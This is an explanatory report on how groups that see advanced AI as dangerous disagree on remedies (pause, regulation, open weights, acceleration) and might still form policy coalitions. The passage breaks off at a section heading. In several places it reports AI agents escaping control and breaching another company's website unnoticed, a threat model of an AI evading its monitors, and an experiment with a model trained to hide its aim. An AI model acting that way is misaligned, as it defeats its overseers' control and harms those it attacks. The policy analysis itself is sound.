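# Policy coalitions among people who agree AI is dangerous but disagree on remedies

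## Agreeing on the danger, disagreeing on the remedy

Many people who believe that advanced AI is dangerous disagree about what to do. Some want governments to halt its development, some want binding rules for the companies that build it, some want those companies to release their models to everyone, and others want careful developers to continue with better safeguards. A policy coalition forms when separate groups such as these work together to pass or block a particular law, treaty or company rule while each keeps its own aims.

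On 15 September 2026 several hundred people met in Washington for the Pro-Human Assembly, a day-long conference that was one attempt at such a coalition. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit advocacy group, organised it. In March the institute had issued the Pro-Human AI Declaration, a list of 33 principles. Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont, spoke at the conference, and Steve Bannon, a strategist in Donald Trump's first White House and now a conservative podcaster, spoke right after him.

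Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon both demanded limits on AI. *AI Fears pair Bernie with Bannon* (Shepard and Birnbaum, 2026) reports that both also warned of potentially catastrophic risks and accused a few very rich men of moving too fast. Bannon said Sanders did "a great job of summarizing the risk", although Sanders had just called Trump's ignorance of the subject embarrassing.

Sanders and Bannon disagreed about what should happen next. Sanders urged Trump to negotiate a treaty with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, who was due in Washington the following week. The treaty would pause the development of advanced AI and ban superintelligence, which usually means AI that exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work. Sanders also wanted Congress to pass a law to do both. Bannon thought Congress was too slow. "This is going to have to be executive action," he said, as Stan (2026)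 reported in *Hit the brakes*. On China, he wanted nearly the opposite of a treaty. He thought the United States should "quarantine" its AI industry from the Chinese Communist Party, cutting the party off from chips and American technology, before turning to rules at home. Curi (2026), in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*, judged that the speakers largely agreed on the need for stronger safeguards but not on which ones.

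Agreeing that AI is dangerous does not settle what to do about it. Even with a majority in Congress that afternoon, the two men would have had to decide whether to negotiate with China or shut it out, and whether to write a statute or press the president to act. They do overlap on export controls. The bill that Sanders introduced a week later names them among the tools for preventing superintelligence abroad, and Bannon wants to stop chips from reaching China. But Sanders would use the controls to keep anyone from building superintelligence, whereas Bannon would use them to keep American technology out of Chinese hands, and these aims could call for different policies as soon as Beijing offered to sign an agreement.

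Neither route was open that week in any case. Trump had dismissed existential fears about AI as "a hoax" the day before the Assembly, and the House of Representatives was about to leave Washington until after the November elections.

### Dangers, remedies and measures

In this report, a danger is a harm that people fear from AI. A remedy is what a group wants done about the danger, such as a ban, a licence, open release or more safety research. A measure is a specific act that some body can adopt, such as a bill, a treaty article or a company rule. For example, Sanders's remedy is to stop superintelligence, and the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which he and Representative Greg Casar of Texas unveiled on 23 September, is a measure for doing so. The bill would ban superintelligence permanently, pause the most advanced development until a new federal department had written safety rules,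 and require developers to get that department's approval before deployment. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison.

A coalition needs a specific measure, because legislators cannot vote on a shared worry or a general remedy. Its members must also prefer that measure to their fallback, which is what they expect to happen if the allies agree on nothing. Sanders was fairly pessimistic about the fallback. Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading AI companies, had just promised to slow their most advanced work, and he called the promises "a start, but it's not enough". Someone who trusts such promises more loses less by rejecting a deal, and can hold out for better terms.

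Most of the disputed remedies target frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, and the developers that build them. Casar stressed that the bill would not pause all AI systems and spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs. So a person can support the bill and still like most AI.

People in this debate use "superintelligence" to mean different things. In his *Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks* (May 2026), Sanders described it as "an artificial mind smarter than any human", able to operate beyond human control. His bill with Casar sets a lower bar. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, applies the term to any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, and also to any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Most people in the field call a system that matches human reasoning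 artificial general intelligence, and superintelligence generally refers to a stage beyond that, as Roll Call noted in *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Trump said at the United Nations that he would call AI "superintelligence" because "artificial" makes it sound fake. Two people can therefore both oppose superintelligence but have different machines in mind, and the difference stays hidden until someone drafts a definition that determines which companies have to stop work.

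### What people fear

The sentence "AI is dangerous" has at least five common meanings.

- Loss of control. AI systems pursue ends that their makers did not intend, and people cannot stop them. Sanders's case rests largely on this. His office's release, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, cites admissions by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their AI had escaped control and hacked into other companies' systems.
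- Misuse. People use AI to do harm that they could not otherwise manage. The same release points to viruses that researchers had created with AI as a sign that someone could develop new bioweapons, with deaths in the tens of millions.
- Concentration of power. A few companies or their owners gain a hold over everyone else. Sanders objected that a handful of the world's richest people had made nearly all the decisions about AI. Bannon complained that AI executives want the public to carry the risk, bailouts included, while they keep the gains.
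- Job loss. Sanders told the Assembly that AI could eliminate tens of millions of jobs and shut young people out of work.
- Harm to children. At a panel on online safety, two parents described the harmful and misleading conversations that their children had had with chatbots before killing themselves.

The actress Ashley Judd spoke at the Assembly about AI's bias against women, and experts from the Future of Life Institute discussed automated weapons. In a draft preamble to *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, the institute listed privacy, national security, family and faith among the things at risk, and claimed "a remarkably broad coalition" against the current course.

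That breadth is real, but it is little evidence of how much any two members share. A bereaved parent may have no opinion on whether machines will outthink humanity, and a researcher who worries about that may see chatbot safety as a worthy cause for someone else. Sanders has nearly all of these fears, which makes him a convenient speaker for such an event but perhaps not typical of its audience.

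### Two disagreements

People who are alarmed about AI disagree about which danger matters most, and those who fear the same danger disagree about which remedy would work. These two disagreements are easy to confuse.

The disagreement over dangers is more visible than the one over remedies. When Sanders announced in early September his plan to ban superintelligent AI, he sided with those who think super-advanced AI could cause a literal apocalypse, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Other critics of the industry see such talk as hype that makes the companies' products sound more powerful than they are, and they want society to focus on what AI does to people on a human scale. Both camps can call AI dangerous in good faith and still want Congress to spend its limited time on different bills.

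Disagreement over remedies is clearest among people who agree on the dangers. On the day the bill came out, Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, said that Sanders and Casar "deserve credit for taking superintelligence seriously". But he declined to endorse their ban, saying a "more measured approach" was necessary. Three weeks earlier, he had even called for an "enforceable, verifiable" deal between Trump and Xi, which is close to what Sanders wanted.

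Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave two main reasons for slowing down in an essay published the weekend before the Assembly. One was AI's growing ability to improve itself. The other was an incident in July in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents, programs that act on their own over many steps, breached the website of the AI company Hugging Face without anyone noticing. Sanders's office also cited OpenAI's runaway agents, but Sanders wanted lawmakers to impose a pause and a ban, while Amodei wanted them to require transparency and encourage outside audits.

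Much of this disagreement depends on facts that nobody yet has. If outside auditors could reliably recognise a model that would escape control, audits might be enough, and a ban would sacrifice a great deal for little extra safety. If they could not, the case for stopping first would be much stronger. The disagreement also depends on what other countries would do. Casar acknowledged that some people, in the technology industry and elsewhere, object to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. Presumably they expect foreign developers to use the time to catch up. His bill would pause American work at once and send diplomats to seek agreements abroad, so its merits depend heavily on whether other countries would follow or race ahead.

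Disagreements over remedies are often harder for a coalition to resolve than disagreements over dangers. People with different fears can frequently pursue their goals together. A rule about chatbots for children does not conflict with a ban on superintelligence, so the supporters of each can vote for both. But people who favor rival remedies for the same danger want conflicting rules on the same question, such as whether an advanced model must wait for a federal department's approval.

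Open weights are probably the most important exception. A developer that releases a model with open weights publishes its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, so anyone can run or alter it. Someone whose main fear is concentration of power may welcome this because it keeps a few companies from having sole control of a powerful tool. Releasing the weights looks reckless to someone whose main fear is misuse, because the developer cannot recall the model once a terrorist has a copy. The two fears lead to opposite measures, so no package can satisfy both.

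On China, Sanders favors a treaty and Bannon a quarantine, but they also seem to disagree about the danger itself. Bannon appears to count Chinese access to advanced AI as a danger in its own right, one serious enough to deal with before any domestic rule, while Sanders treats competition between the United States and China as part of what makes AI dangerous. Evidence about whether inspectors could verify a treaty might narrow this disagreement but would not fully resolve it.

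### Who the allies are

The groups involved are more varied than the two headline speakers suggest. Advocacy organisations such as the Future of Life Institute and the Alliance for Secure AI do much of the organising, and researchers lend authority. The Next Web reported in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* that Sanders invited Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, to brief senators privately the day after the Assembly, along with the physicist Max Tegmark and the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra.

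Staff at the AI companies have joined in too, sometimes against their employers' interests. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, supported the Sanders and Casar bill, arguing that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong". Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, called an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the present path. The Associated Press carried both statements in *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). Whether the companies themselves can be allies is more contested.

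Union leaders take part mainly to protect jobs. The heads of several major unions appeared with Sanders to warn about AI's ability to replace workers, as Shapero reported in *Bernie Sanders, labor leaders warn of AI risks for workers*. Child-safety advocates and religious leaders of various denominations attended the Assembly, according to NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, backed a pause on advanced AI the day after the Assembly.

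People who think the danger is overblown are opponents of these coalitions, or occasionally allies on a single vote. In the week of the Assembly, the House was preparing to vote on the Ratepayer Protection Act, a bill meant to shield households from the energy costs of new data centres. A representative could support it solely out of concern for electricity prices. House Speaker Mike Johnson was a borderline case. He accepted that lawmakers might "potentially" need to impose guardrails, but he opposed a moratorium and said that the threat to every American was losing the race to China.

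Working together can be difficult even for groups that agree on the danger. Advocates concerned with AI risk and the Sanders camp have at times backed rival candidates in Democratic primaries. In North Carolina, Sanders endorsed Nida Allam against Representative Valerie Foushee, whose supporters included a super PAC (a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections) led by the AI safety advocate Brad Carson. Foushee won narrowly in March, according to Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry*. Criticism of one ally can also hurt the others. After Sanders arranged to bring Chinese scientists to the Capitol, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent attacked him for "inviting foreign nationals to tell the United States how to regulate AI", Responsible Statecraft reported. The charge is awkward for those on Bannon's side, whose followers want China shut out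 altogether.

The Assembly's speakers could share a platform without settling these disagreements, because a conference does not have to produce a bill. Once there is a measure to draft, sign, block or defend, each group has to decide how much of its own remedy to give up and which allies to accept. What can such groups do together, and what do they lose by doing it?

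## The four main remedies and the beliefs that separate them

Most proposals from people who take the danger seriously fall under four headings: a pause or ban, binding regulation, open release, and acceleration with safeguards. Many mix them, such as the Sanders and Casar bill, which combines a ban, a pause and a licence. A group that joins a coalition usually has to give up part of its remedy, and its allies can better guess which part if they know why the group wants that remedy.

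### A pause or a ban

People who want to stop AI development believe that nobody knows how to solve alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals people intend. Engineers have made most technologies safe by learning from accidents. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* popularised the argument, think this method fails for superintelligence because the first serious accident could leave nobody to learn from it. People in this camp want governments to stop every developer at once, because they think one careful company cannot fix the problem while its rivals carry on.

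In November 2025 researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where both men work, published a draft treaty to do this. It would postpone superintelligence, possibly for decades, until people found ways to make it safe. The United States and China would lead a group of countries that limited the computing power used in training, tracked AI chips and banned some research. Aaron Scher, a co-author, presented the plan in a talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* An international body would monitor development, and countries that broke the rules could face sanctions or even the destruction of their AI infrastructure. Scher conceded that inspectors might struggle to tell harmless AI work from dangerous work. This is a serious problem because the chips that train a new model can also run an old one for customers.

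Critics of a pause often picture one country stopping alone while China races ahead. Scott Alexander satirizes them in the dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. The supporter keeps explaining that both countries would stop training new models and that people could keep using existing ones, but the opponent keeps asking about China. The supporter would rather discuss the real difficulties, such as China refusing to sign an agreement or secretly cheating after signing one.

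Pause supporters also disagree about whether a pause should ever end. The campaign group PauseAI wants development to stop until people can do it safely, while the more radical Stop AI wants nobody to build superintelligence at all. The two groups can cooperate for a long time because their disagreement matters only once a moratorium is in place.

Many of these advocates distrust any plan that needs the companies' consent. *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies “No”*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, cautions officials against negotiating with AI companies. It argues that even if OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tried to shut the company down, OpenAI and its partner Microsoft would resist and might replace him.

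### Binding regulation

Supporters of binding regulation think companies can build advanced AI safely enough if outsiders have the power to check their work and stop it. Their tools include licences, which a developer needs before it trains or releases a model, and audits, in which outsiders examine the model and the developer's safety work. Another is liability, which makes a developer pay for the harm its model causes, so the government doesn't have to decide in advance what a safe design looks like. But liability is a weak deterrent against the largest harms, since no company could pay for the damage from a pandemic.

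In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked lawmakers mainly for transparency and encouragement of audits. By November, his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* called for compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, and evaluators working inside the companies with access similar to that of employees. Under his proposal, governments could block risky training, and a company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The wait is intended to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors with little human involvement.

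The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job, which Mowshowitz calls the "operational excellence" theory of alignment. The case for regulation depends quite heavily on this theory. If disasters come from sloppy work, an inspector can find it and order the company to fix it, but if they come from problems nobody understands, a company can pass every inspection and still lose control of its model. So some people who want a long halt doubt that regulators could write rules that reliably separate sound arguments for a system's safety from unsound ones.

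Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed starting with voluntary testing, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war*. A standards body that the industry would fund and the federal government would oversee would test models before release, and its reviews could later become binding rules.

Strict licensing can amount to a pause. If a regulator requires convincing evidence of safety before granting a licence, and no developer can provide it, development stops. Supporters of a pause and supporters of regulation can therefore back the same licensing bill while expecting very different results from it.

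### Open release with decentralised defence

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, worries about both AI and whoever ends up controlling it. In 2023 he proposed "d/acc", where "acc" stands for acceleration and the "d" for defensive, decentralised or democratic. He wants to speed up technologies that help people protect themselves, such as vaccines, cleaner indoor air and more secure software, and to spread them widely so that nobody depends on a single protector. He is also open to some limits on AI, and in 2025 he discussed giving governments a way to cut the world's computing power sharply for a year or two in an emergency.

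*Contra Scott on SURA* (Buterin, 2026) describes two schools of thought about the next few years. People in the first expect AI to be a revolution on the scale of industrialisation. They want everyone to share it, because in the nineteenth century the countries that had not industrialised were at the mercy of those that had. People in the second think superintelligence powerful enough to destroy the world could be less than three years away, and they are appalled that anyone is building it. Buterin says he has only medium confidence about any of this. He sympathises with developers of open-weight models in China and elsewhere, partly because he does not want a small group in one country deciding who gets access to the technology.

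In July 2026 Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others defended open release in a public letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026). They compared open-weight models to open-source software, which supports most of the internet. They also argued that attackers can breach closed models, and that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, so relying on a few of them creates a "small number of single points of failure" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). When the weights are open, they argued, many researchers can look for flaws and develop safeguards.

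People who fear concentrated power and people who think AI is not very dangerous can both sign such a letter. Asking what they would want if the danger were real helps tell them apart. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* similarly asks people who dismiss the risk of uncontrolled superintelligence what they would think of restraint if they changed their minds. Someone who denies the danger may well answer that restraint would then make sense. Someone who fears concentration already accepts that AI is dangerous, and objects to rules that would leave a few companies or governments in charge of it. They might support a pause that also bound the leading companies, but would oppose a rule that restricted only open models.

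The signatories' commercial interests make it harder to tell what they believe about safety. Nvidia sells chips to people who run models of every kind, so it benefits from wide release whatever its executives believe. But Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* that the companies leading in closed models would gain most from a crackdown on open ones. Having a commercial interest doesn't make either side's argument wrong.

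### Acceleration with safeguards

A fourth group thinks the safest course is for careful developers to stay ahead. In *Three Points About AI Safety*, the economics blogger Nicholas Decker (2026) writes that the likely threat is an AI that behaves like a cancer, evading the AI systems that monitor it for long enough to do great damage, perhaps with biological weapons or by convincing governments that they were under nuclear attack. Companies can reduce this risk by paying for more monitoring during training, or by delaying when something looks risky. Both are expensive, so a company needs a lead over its rivals and some market power to afford them. Decker argues that if the leaders paused now, the companies behind them would catch up and the whole industry would take more risks. Mechanize, an AI company, sponsored his post, though he says his views are independent.

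Some supporters add that safety researchers need advanced models to study. *AI pause will likely backfire*, an early essay against a pause, argues that before GPT-3's release in 2020, researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to experiment on, so they spent their time on theory, philosophical argument and toy problems. It concludes that alignment research might not flourish if governments halted work on capabilities. But researchers during a pause today would still have today's models, which are far more capable than anything from before 2020.

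The pseudonymous writer CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, believes that Anthropic in effect follows this remedy. On this account, the company means to race to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, then pause and use its lead for alignment research. It would then continue to superintelligence and try to take some decisive action to make the world secure. CA23 says in the strategy's favour that it is one of very few fully worked-out plans, that commercial success brings political influence, and that Anthropic has probably pushed its competitors toward better safety practices. CA23 still thinks the strategy is deeply flawed, partly because Anthropic's lead at the crucial moment may be less than a month, which would leave very little time for the alignment research.

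### Two letters in July 2026

Two public letters to Washington gave different accounts of the danger. The open-weights letter came out on 24 July, and employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) four days later. *Pacing the Frontier* said that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI's capabilities could then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control them. It asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

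Both letters responded to OpenAI's recent disclosure of the July breach by its agents and to the release of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model roughly as capable as the best closed models. Axios described the two camps as holding competing theories of danger. The chief executives of Nvidia and Meta, Jensen Huang and Mark Zuckerberg, feared that a few gatekeepers would control AI, while Amodei and the people behind the pacing letter feared that powerful capabilities would spread faster than anyone could contain them.

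Support for the two letters overlaps more than this suggests. Twenty-five companies and groups signed the open-weights letter at first, but not OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. By 2 August Willison counted 235 signatories, including OpenAI, and Microsoft later reported more than 270. Altman said OpenAI's researchers had also helped shape the pacing letter. Meta signed the open-weights letter as a company, while its chief AI scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed the pacing letter as an individual. A person can sign both, since the open-weights letter asks Washington not to restrict open models and the pacing letter asks it to build tools for slowing down.

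Anyone who wants both open weights and a government power to slow AI development will have to decide what happens when an open-weight model reaches the frontier. Nobody can recall published weights, so that power could slow the next generation of models but would do nothing about the current one.

Anthropic did not sign the open-weights letter, and Amodei replied to it on 27 July. He warned that authoritarian governments might build stronger models than American companies had, and people might use open models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. He asked for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs and which the letter had defended as a legitimate technique. He also said that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open weights. The immediate dispute was therefore over what Chinese developers may learn from American models and who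 should test the strongest models before release, rather than over whether to allow open release at all.

### Plan A, Plan C and stopping alone

That autumn, people who agreed that superintelligence could kill everyone began to quarrel over strategy. Scott Alexander's essay *Against SURA* divided their strategies into two. Plan A covers every attempt to get a global pause, and Plan C covers everything else. In the version of Plan C that Alexander wants to keep available, the most safety-minded companies build as long a lead as they can. When they are close to building dangerous superintelligence, they pause, focus on alignment, and release a safer system just before less careful companies catch up.

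Alexander took the name Plan A from *AI 2040*, a set of scenarios for managing advanced AI. Its own Plan A is a negotiated slowdown that includes a pause of about a year, with AI reaching the level of top human experts in roughly five years. Some people want a much longer halt, which the scenarios call Plan S, because they doubt that expert-level AI would help much with the hardest parts of alignment. Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* collects objections to Plan A, including that America would never do it, that China would never do it, that it is too fast, and that it is far too slow.

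Alexander prefers Plan A. He criticized a view he called SURA ("Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness"), which he thought was becoming dominant among people worried about AI. It holds that companies that take alignment seriously must stop even if others continue, that their employees should quit even if they work on safety, and that countries should restrict AI whatever their rivals do. He complained that its supporters had "no plan for what happens if race dynamics continue anyway".

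Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, summarised Alexander's argument before attacking it. Plan A is the best option but probably will not happen, and Plan C works in many of the futures where humanity survives. Plan C needs companies full of people who care about alignment, but SURA's advocates tell those people to leave. The advocates therefore give up their fallback to make a treaty more likely, and Alexander doubts that they make it more likely at all.

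Mowshowitz agreed with what he called Alexander's strongest point, that a treaty might well fail and people should prepare for this. But he thought reasonable versions of SURA would probably help Plan C as well. In his view, employees obviously alert the public when they quit and explain why, and racing uses up time that both plans need. He also found it hard to escape the thought that building something that might kill everyone is wrong, whatever the builder hopes to achieve. Even so, he judged the practical differences smaller than they look.

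In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) thought Alexander had attacked a weak version of a unilateral pause. In Irving's version, one leading company announces that it has stopped all its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller capability research too. It defines the pause in terms of its own teams and projects, which is much easier than agreeing on a definition with everyone else, and invites other companies and countries to improve the definition over time. Staff move to alignment and products, so they keep their jobs and the company keeps earning. If the others do not follow, the company resumes training.

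This version removes much of what Alexander objected to, because the company has a plan for what happens if the race continues. The company loses some of its lead but keeps its staff. Alexander could answer that a company should promise to pause if its rivals do, since it gives up nothing until they agree. Irving thinks such a promise is not necessarily easier to get. To act on it, a company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals had stopped, and companies tend not to act on such evidence.

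Irving's plan has a similar problem later on, when the company must decide whether enough rivals have followed. One commenter on *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities* called a unilateral pause an irreversible, one-time move with very little chance of spreading worldwide. But another asked what the alternative was, since it seemed implausible that Anthropic would solve alignment in time while whoever overtook it could not. A conditional pause answers part of the first objection because training can restart, but a second pause may not surprise the world.

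Buterin objected to Plan C on moral grounds. He compared it with a much cruder case for American dominance and wrote that "functionally, the two plans amount to basically the exact same thing". In both, people who think they are the good guys accelerate to keep power from the bad guys. Nearly every group thinks it is the good one, so if everyone reasons like this, everyone races. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Ben Pace, 2026) quotes Alexander's reply that his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments and his second is a pause among the most safety-minded companies. Alexander accepted that the companies might fail to agree.

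Both sides want a mutual pause. They disagree about what safety-minded people should do while there isn't one, and whether staying in the race makes a pause less likely.

### The beliefs behind the remedies

Five beliefs account for much of the disagreement. The first is how soon AI could become catastrophic. Decker sees "no realistic path to AI killing us all" for at least three years, while many signatories of the pacing letter think automated AI research is close. In June Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's internal code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. By itself, that is weak evidence that automated research is close, because writing code is only part of research. Better evidence would be how long a company takes to make a given improvement as AI takes over more of the work. If that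 time kept shrinking, Decker would have reason to worry sooner, and if progress stalled because experiments and computing power were scarce, those signatories could worry a little less. Shorter timelines do not favour one remedy, because they make a pause more urgent but also leave less time to negotiate one, which makes Plan C look more necessary.

People also disagree about how hard alignment is. Plan C works only if a short burst of effort at the end can make a dangerous system safe. Pause supporters think researchers need years or decades, and some doubt that more time under present methods would be enough. Mowshowitz is unsure, and allows that the problem could be hopeless or quite solvable. In one useful experiment, one team would train a model to pursue a hidden aim and a second team would try to find it. If the second team kept succeeding as models grew stronger, that would favour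 audits and Plan C, while growing failure would favour stopping. No such test can fully settle the question, because a model that could overpower its makers might behave differently from the weaker ones they had tested.

Another question is whether rivals, particularly China, would stop. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* finds some hope in a speech in which Xi Jinping said that AI must be "secure and controllable", but a speech is weak evidence. Chinese agreement to let foreign inspectors count chips, or to delay a finished model, would be much stronger evidence, and a refusal of a serious American offer should discourage pause supporters. Irving's conditional pause could produce such evidence with limited downside, at least about companies. Kimi K3 strengthens both sides' arguments because it shows that Chinese developers could exploit an American pause, and that racing may not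 give American companies much of a lead.

Whether concentration or spread is worse depends partly on whether attackers or defenders gain more when anyone can run a powerful model. If open models mostly help people find and fix weaknesses in software, the case for open release is stronger. If someone uses an open model to make a weapon that defenders cannot stop, many supporters of open release would probably reconsider. The fear of concentration would seem more justified if the closed companies cut off rivals or whole countries for commercial or political reasons, or hid serious failures. The escape of OpenAI's agents supports the arguments against both concentration and spread. A closed company lost control of its system, as the open-weights letter warned could happen, and the incident also showed what others might do with a system that strong.

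The last belief concerns whether governments can undo a bad law. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026), who founded the research group AI Impacts, argues that people worry far too much about excessive regulation. She thinks the harm it would do is minuscule compared with that of failing to stop dangerous AI, and that humanity is unlikely to forget something so useful forever. She compares the worriers to a person on fire who refuses water for fear of never getting warm again. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, the pseudonymous wolajacy (2026) argues that AI depends on a huge flow of investment that would be hard to restart. If so, "a pause probably equals an AI winter", a long period of little funding or interest.

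Governments restricted both nuclear power and human cloning, and for many years neither recovered the momentum its supporters had hoped for. Pause supporters see this as evidence that stopping can work, while wolajacy would presumably see it as evidence that a stop can last too long. A law that expires on a fixed date unless legislators renew it would ease that worry without settling who is right, but the release of a model's weights cannot be made to expire. It would help to know how quickly other restricted fields recovered once governments relaxed the rules.

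Evidence will not settle every disagreement. Buterin would probably dislike Plan C even if it had a good chance of working, because he objects to one group imposing its will on others. wolajacy thinks never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction, which is partly a judgement about what matters. Still, arguments sometimes change minds. In *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?*, Herd and cousin_it (2026) exchanged drafts in private and revised them until both were satisfied. Each convinced the other on many points and their positions moved much closer, though both had chosen to argue patiently.

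The table gives the typical beliefs behind each remedy. Individual supporters often differ on one or two of them.

| Remedy | How soon? | How hard is alignment? | Would rivals or China stop? | Is concentration or spread worse? | Can governments undo a bad law? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause or ban | Perhaps within a few years | Very hard, and nobody knows how to do it | Yes, if each side can check the other | Both are bad, since nobody can control superintelligence | Yes, and delay costs little beside extinction |
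| Binding regulation | Soon enough to need rules now | Manageable with careful work and outside checks | Perhaps later, and domestic rules can come first | Usually spread | Yes, if legislators revise the rules as they learn |
| Open release with decentralised defence | Uncertain, and perhaps gradual | Easier if many people can examine the models | Not all of them, so others need defences | Concentration | Doubtful, if the law protects a few leading companies |
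| Acceleration with safeguards | From a few years to longer | Solvable with a lead and advanced models to study | Probably not in time | Spread to careless developers | Doubtful, since a pause could end investment |

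## Agreeing on a measure without agreeing on the reasons

The four camps will probably not settle how hard alignment is, or whether China would stop, before the next bill comes to a vote, but they may not have to. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1994) studied a similar problem in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, the text of his Tanner Lectures at Harvard. He asked how judges who disagree about liberty, equality and the point of punishment manage to decide cases together, and found that they seldom agree on a theory and usually do not try. They agree on who wins the case and on a fairly narrow reason for it, and they leave the deeper questions open. Sunstein called this an incompletely theorized agreement.

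In an example from Dorf on Law's *Dworkin, Determinacy and the War on Terror* (2013), people can agree that Sheila is the best person for a job without agreeing on exactly what makes an ideal candidate. Sunstein's *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (Harvard Law Review, 1995) describes how judges who get stuck on a general question move to something more particular and see whether they agree on that.

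### Three kinds of agreement

An agreement can be incomplete in different places, and Sunstein distinguished three kinds.

People may agree on an abstract principle but disagree about how to apply it. Nearly everyone thinks murder is wrong, but people disagree about abortion, and many who favour racial equality disagree about affirmative action. Abstract agreements can still be useful. After the fall of communism, East European countries adopted constitutions full of abstract provisions, and people then fought over what the provisions meant. American legislators have similarly created large regulatory agencies by agreeing that rules should be "feasible" or "reasonable" and leaving officials who were not part of the agreement to work out what that requires.

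People may also agree on a mid-level principle but disagree about the theory that justifies it and how it applies to particular cases. For example, they may accept that a government must not discriminate by race but hold different theories of equality and disagree about whether a prison may separate inmates by race when tensions are severe.

Sunstein was most interested in cases where people agree on a particular outcome and disagree only about the theory behind it. His best-known example is the protection of endangered species. Some people think humans have obligations to nature itself, others want stable ecosystems, and others hope that an obscure plant will turn out to contain a medicine. All of them can support the same law, and they share a modest reason for it, roughly that these species should not disappear, without giving up their deeper reasons. Those deeper reasons still matter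 later, since someone who cares only about medicines might lose interest in a plant once chemists have learned to make its useful compounds.

Sanders and Bannon both accept that AI is dangerous, but that abstract agreement doesn't settle whether to negotiate with Beijing or shut it out. "No company should deploy a system it cannot control" would be a mid-level principle. Supporters of a pause and supporters of regulation could both sign it while disagreeing about whether control fails because nobody understands the problem or because the work is careless. They would also disagree about whether a model that had passed an outside audit counted as under control. A coalition that wants a law needs to agree on a particular outcome, the passage of a specific bill with its definitions and penalties.

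Legislators can pass a vague bill, as they have when they told agencies to be reasonable, but allies who do this only postpone their dispute and leave someone else to decide it. If Congress required only "adequate safeguards" for frontier models, an agency head could turn the phrase into something close to a ban or into a form that companies fill in once a year, so each ally would have to hope that the next appointee favored its reading.

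Agreement on abstractions is also useful. Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, argued that agreement on phrases such as "freedom of speech" is crucial for making a constitution, while agreement on particular doctrines and practices is crucial for living under one. He also noted in the lectures that democratic politics has no taboo on grand theories, and that such theories helped drive the New Deal and the women's and environmental movements. The claim that "AI is dangerous" can draw a large crowd, and that is probably necessary to get any bill at all.

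### Rawls's overlapping consensus

Sunstein's idea resembles the political philosopher John Rawls's older idea of an overlapping consensus, in which each group endorses the same principles of justice for reasons drawn from its own outlook. Rawls used it to explain how a free society could be stable when its citizens hold incompatible religious and moral views. A Catholic, a Kantian and a utilitarian might all support freedom of conscience, but on different grounds.

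Rawls and Sunstein both looked for agreement that lets people keep their deepest convictions. Rawls was more interested in how people who disagree on particulars can agree on abstractions, and Sunstein in how people who disagree on general principles can agree on individual cases. Sunstein acknowledged that both happen.

An organiser of an AI coalition who follows Rawls would look for principles that all the camps could endorse, such as that humans should remain in charge of their own future, and hope that policies followed from them. One who follows Sunstein would start from a draft bill and ask each camp whether it could accept the text. The first approach is difficult because the camps already share many such principles and still disagree about policy. Buterin and Amodei both want humans to stay in charge, but Buterin fears a few gatekeepers and Amodei fears powerful models that nobody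 can recall.

### One measure, four reasons

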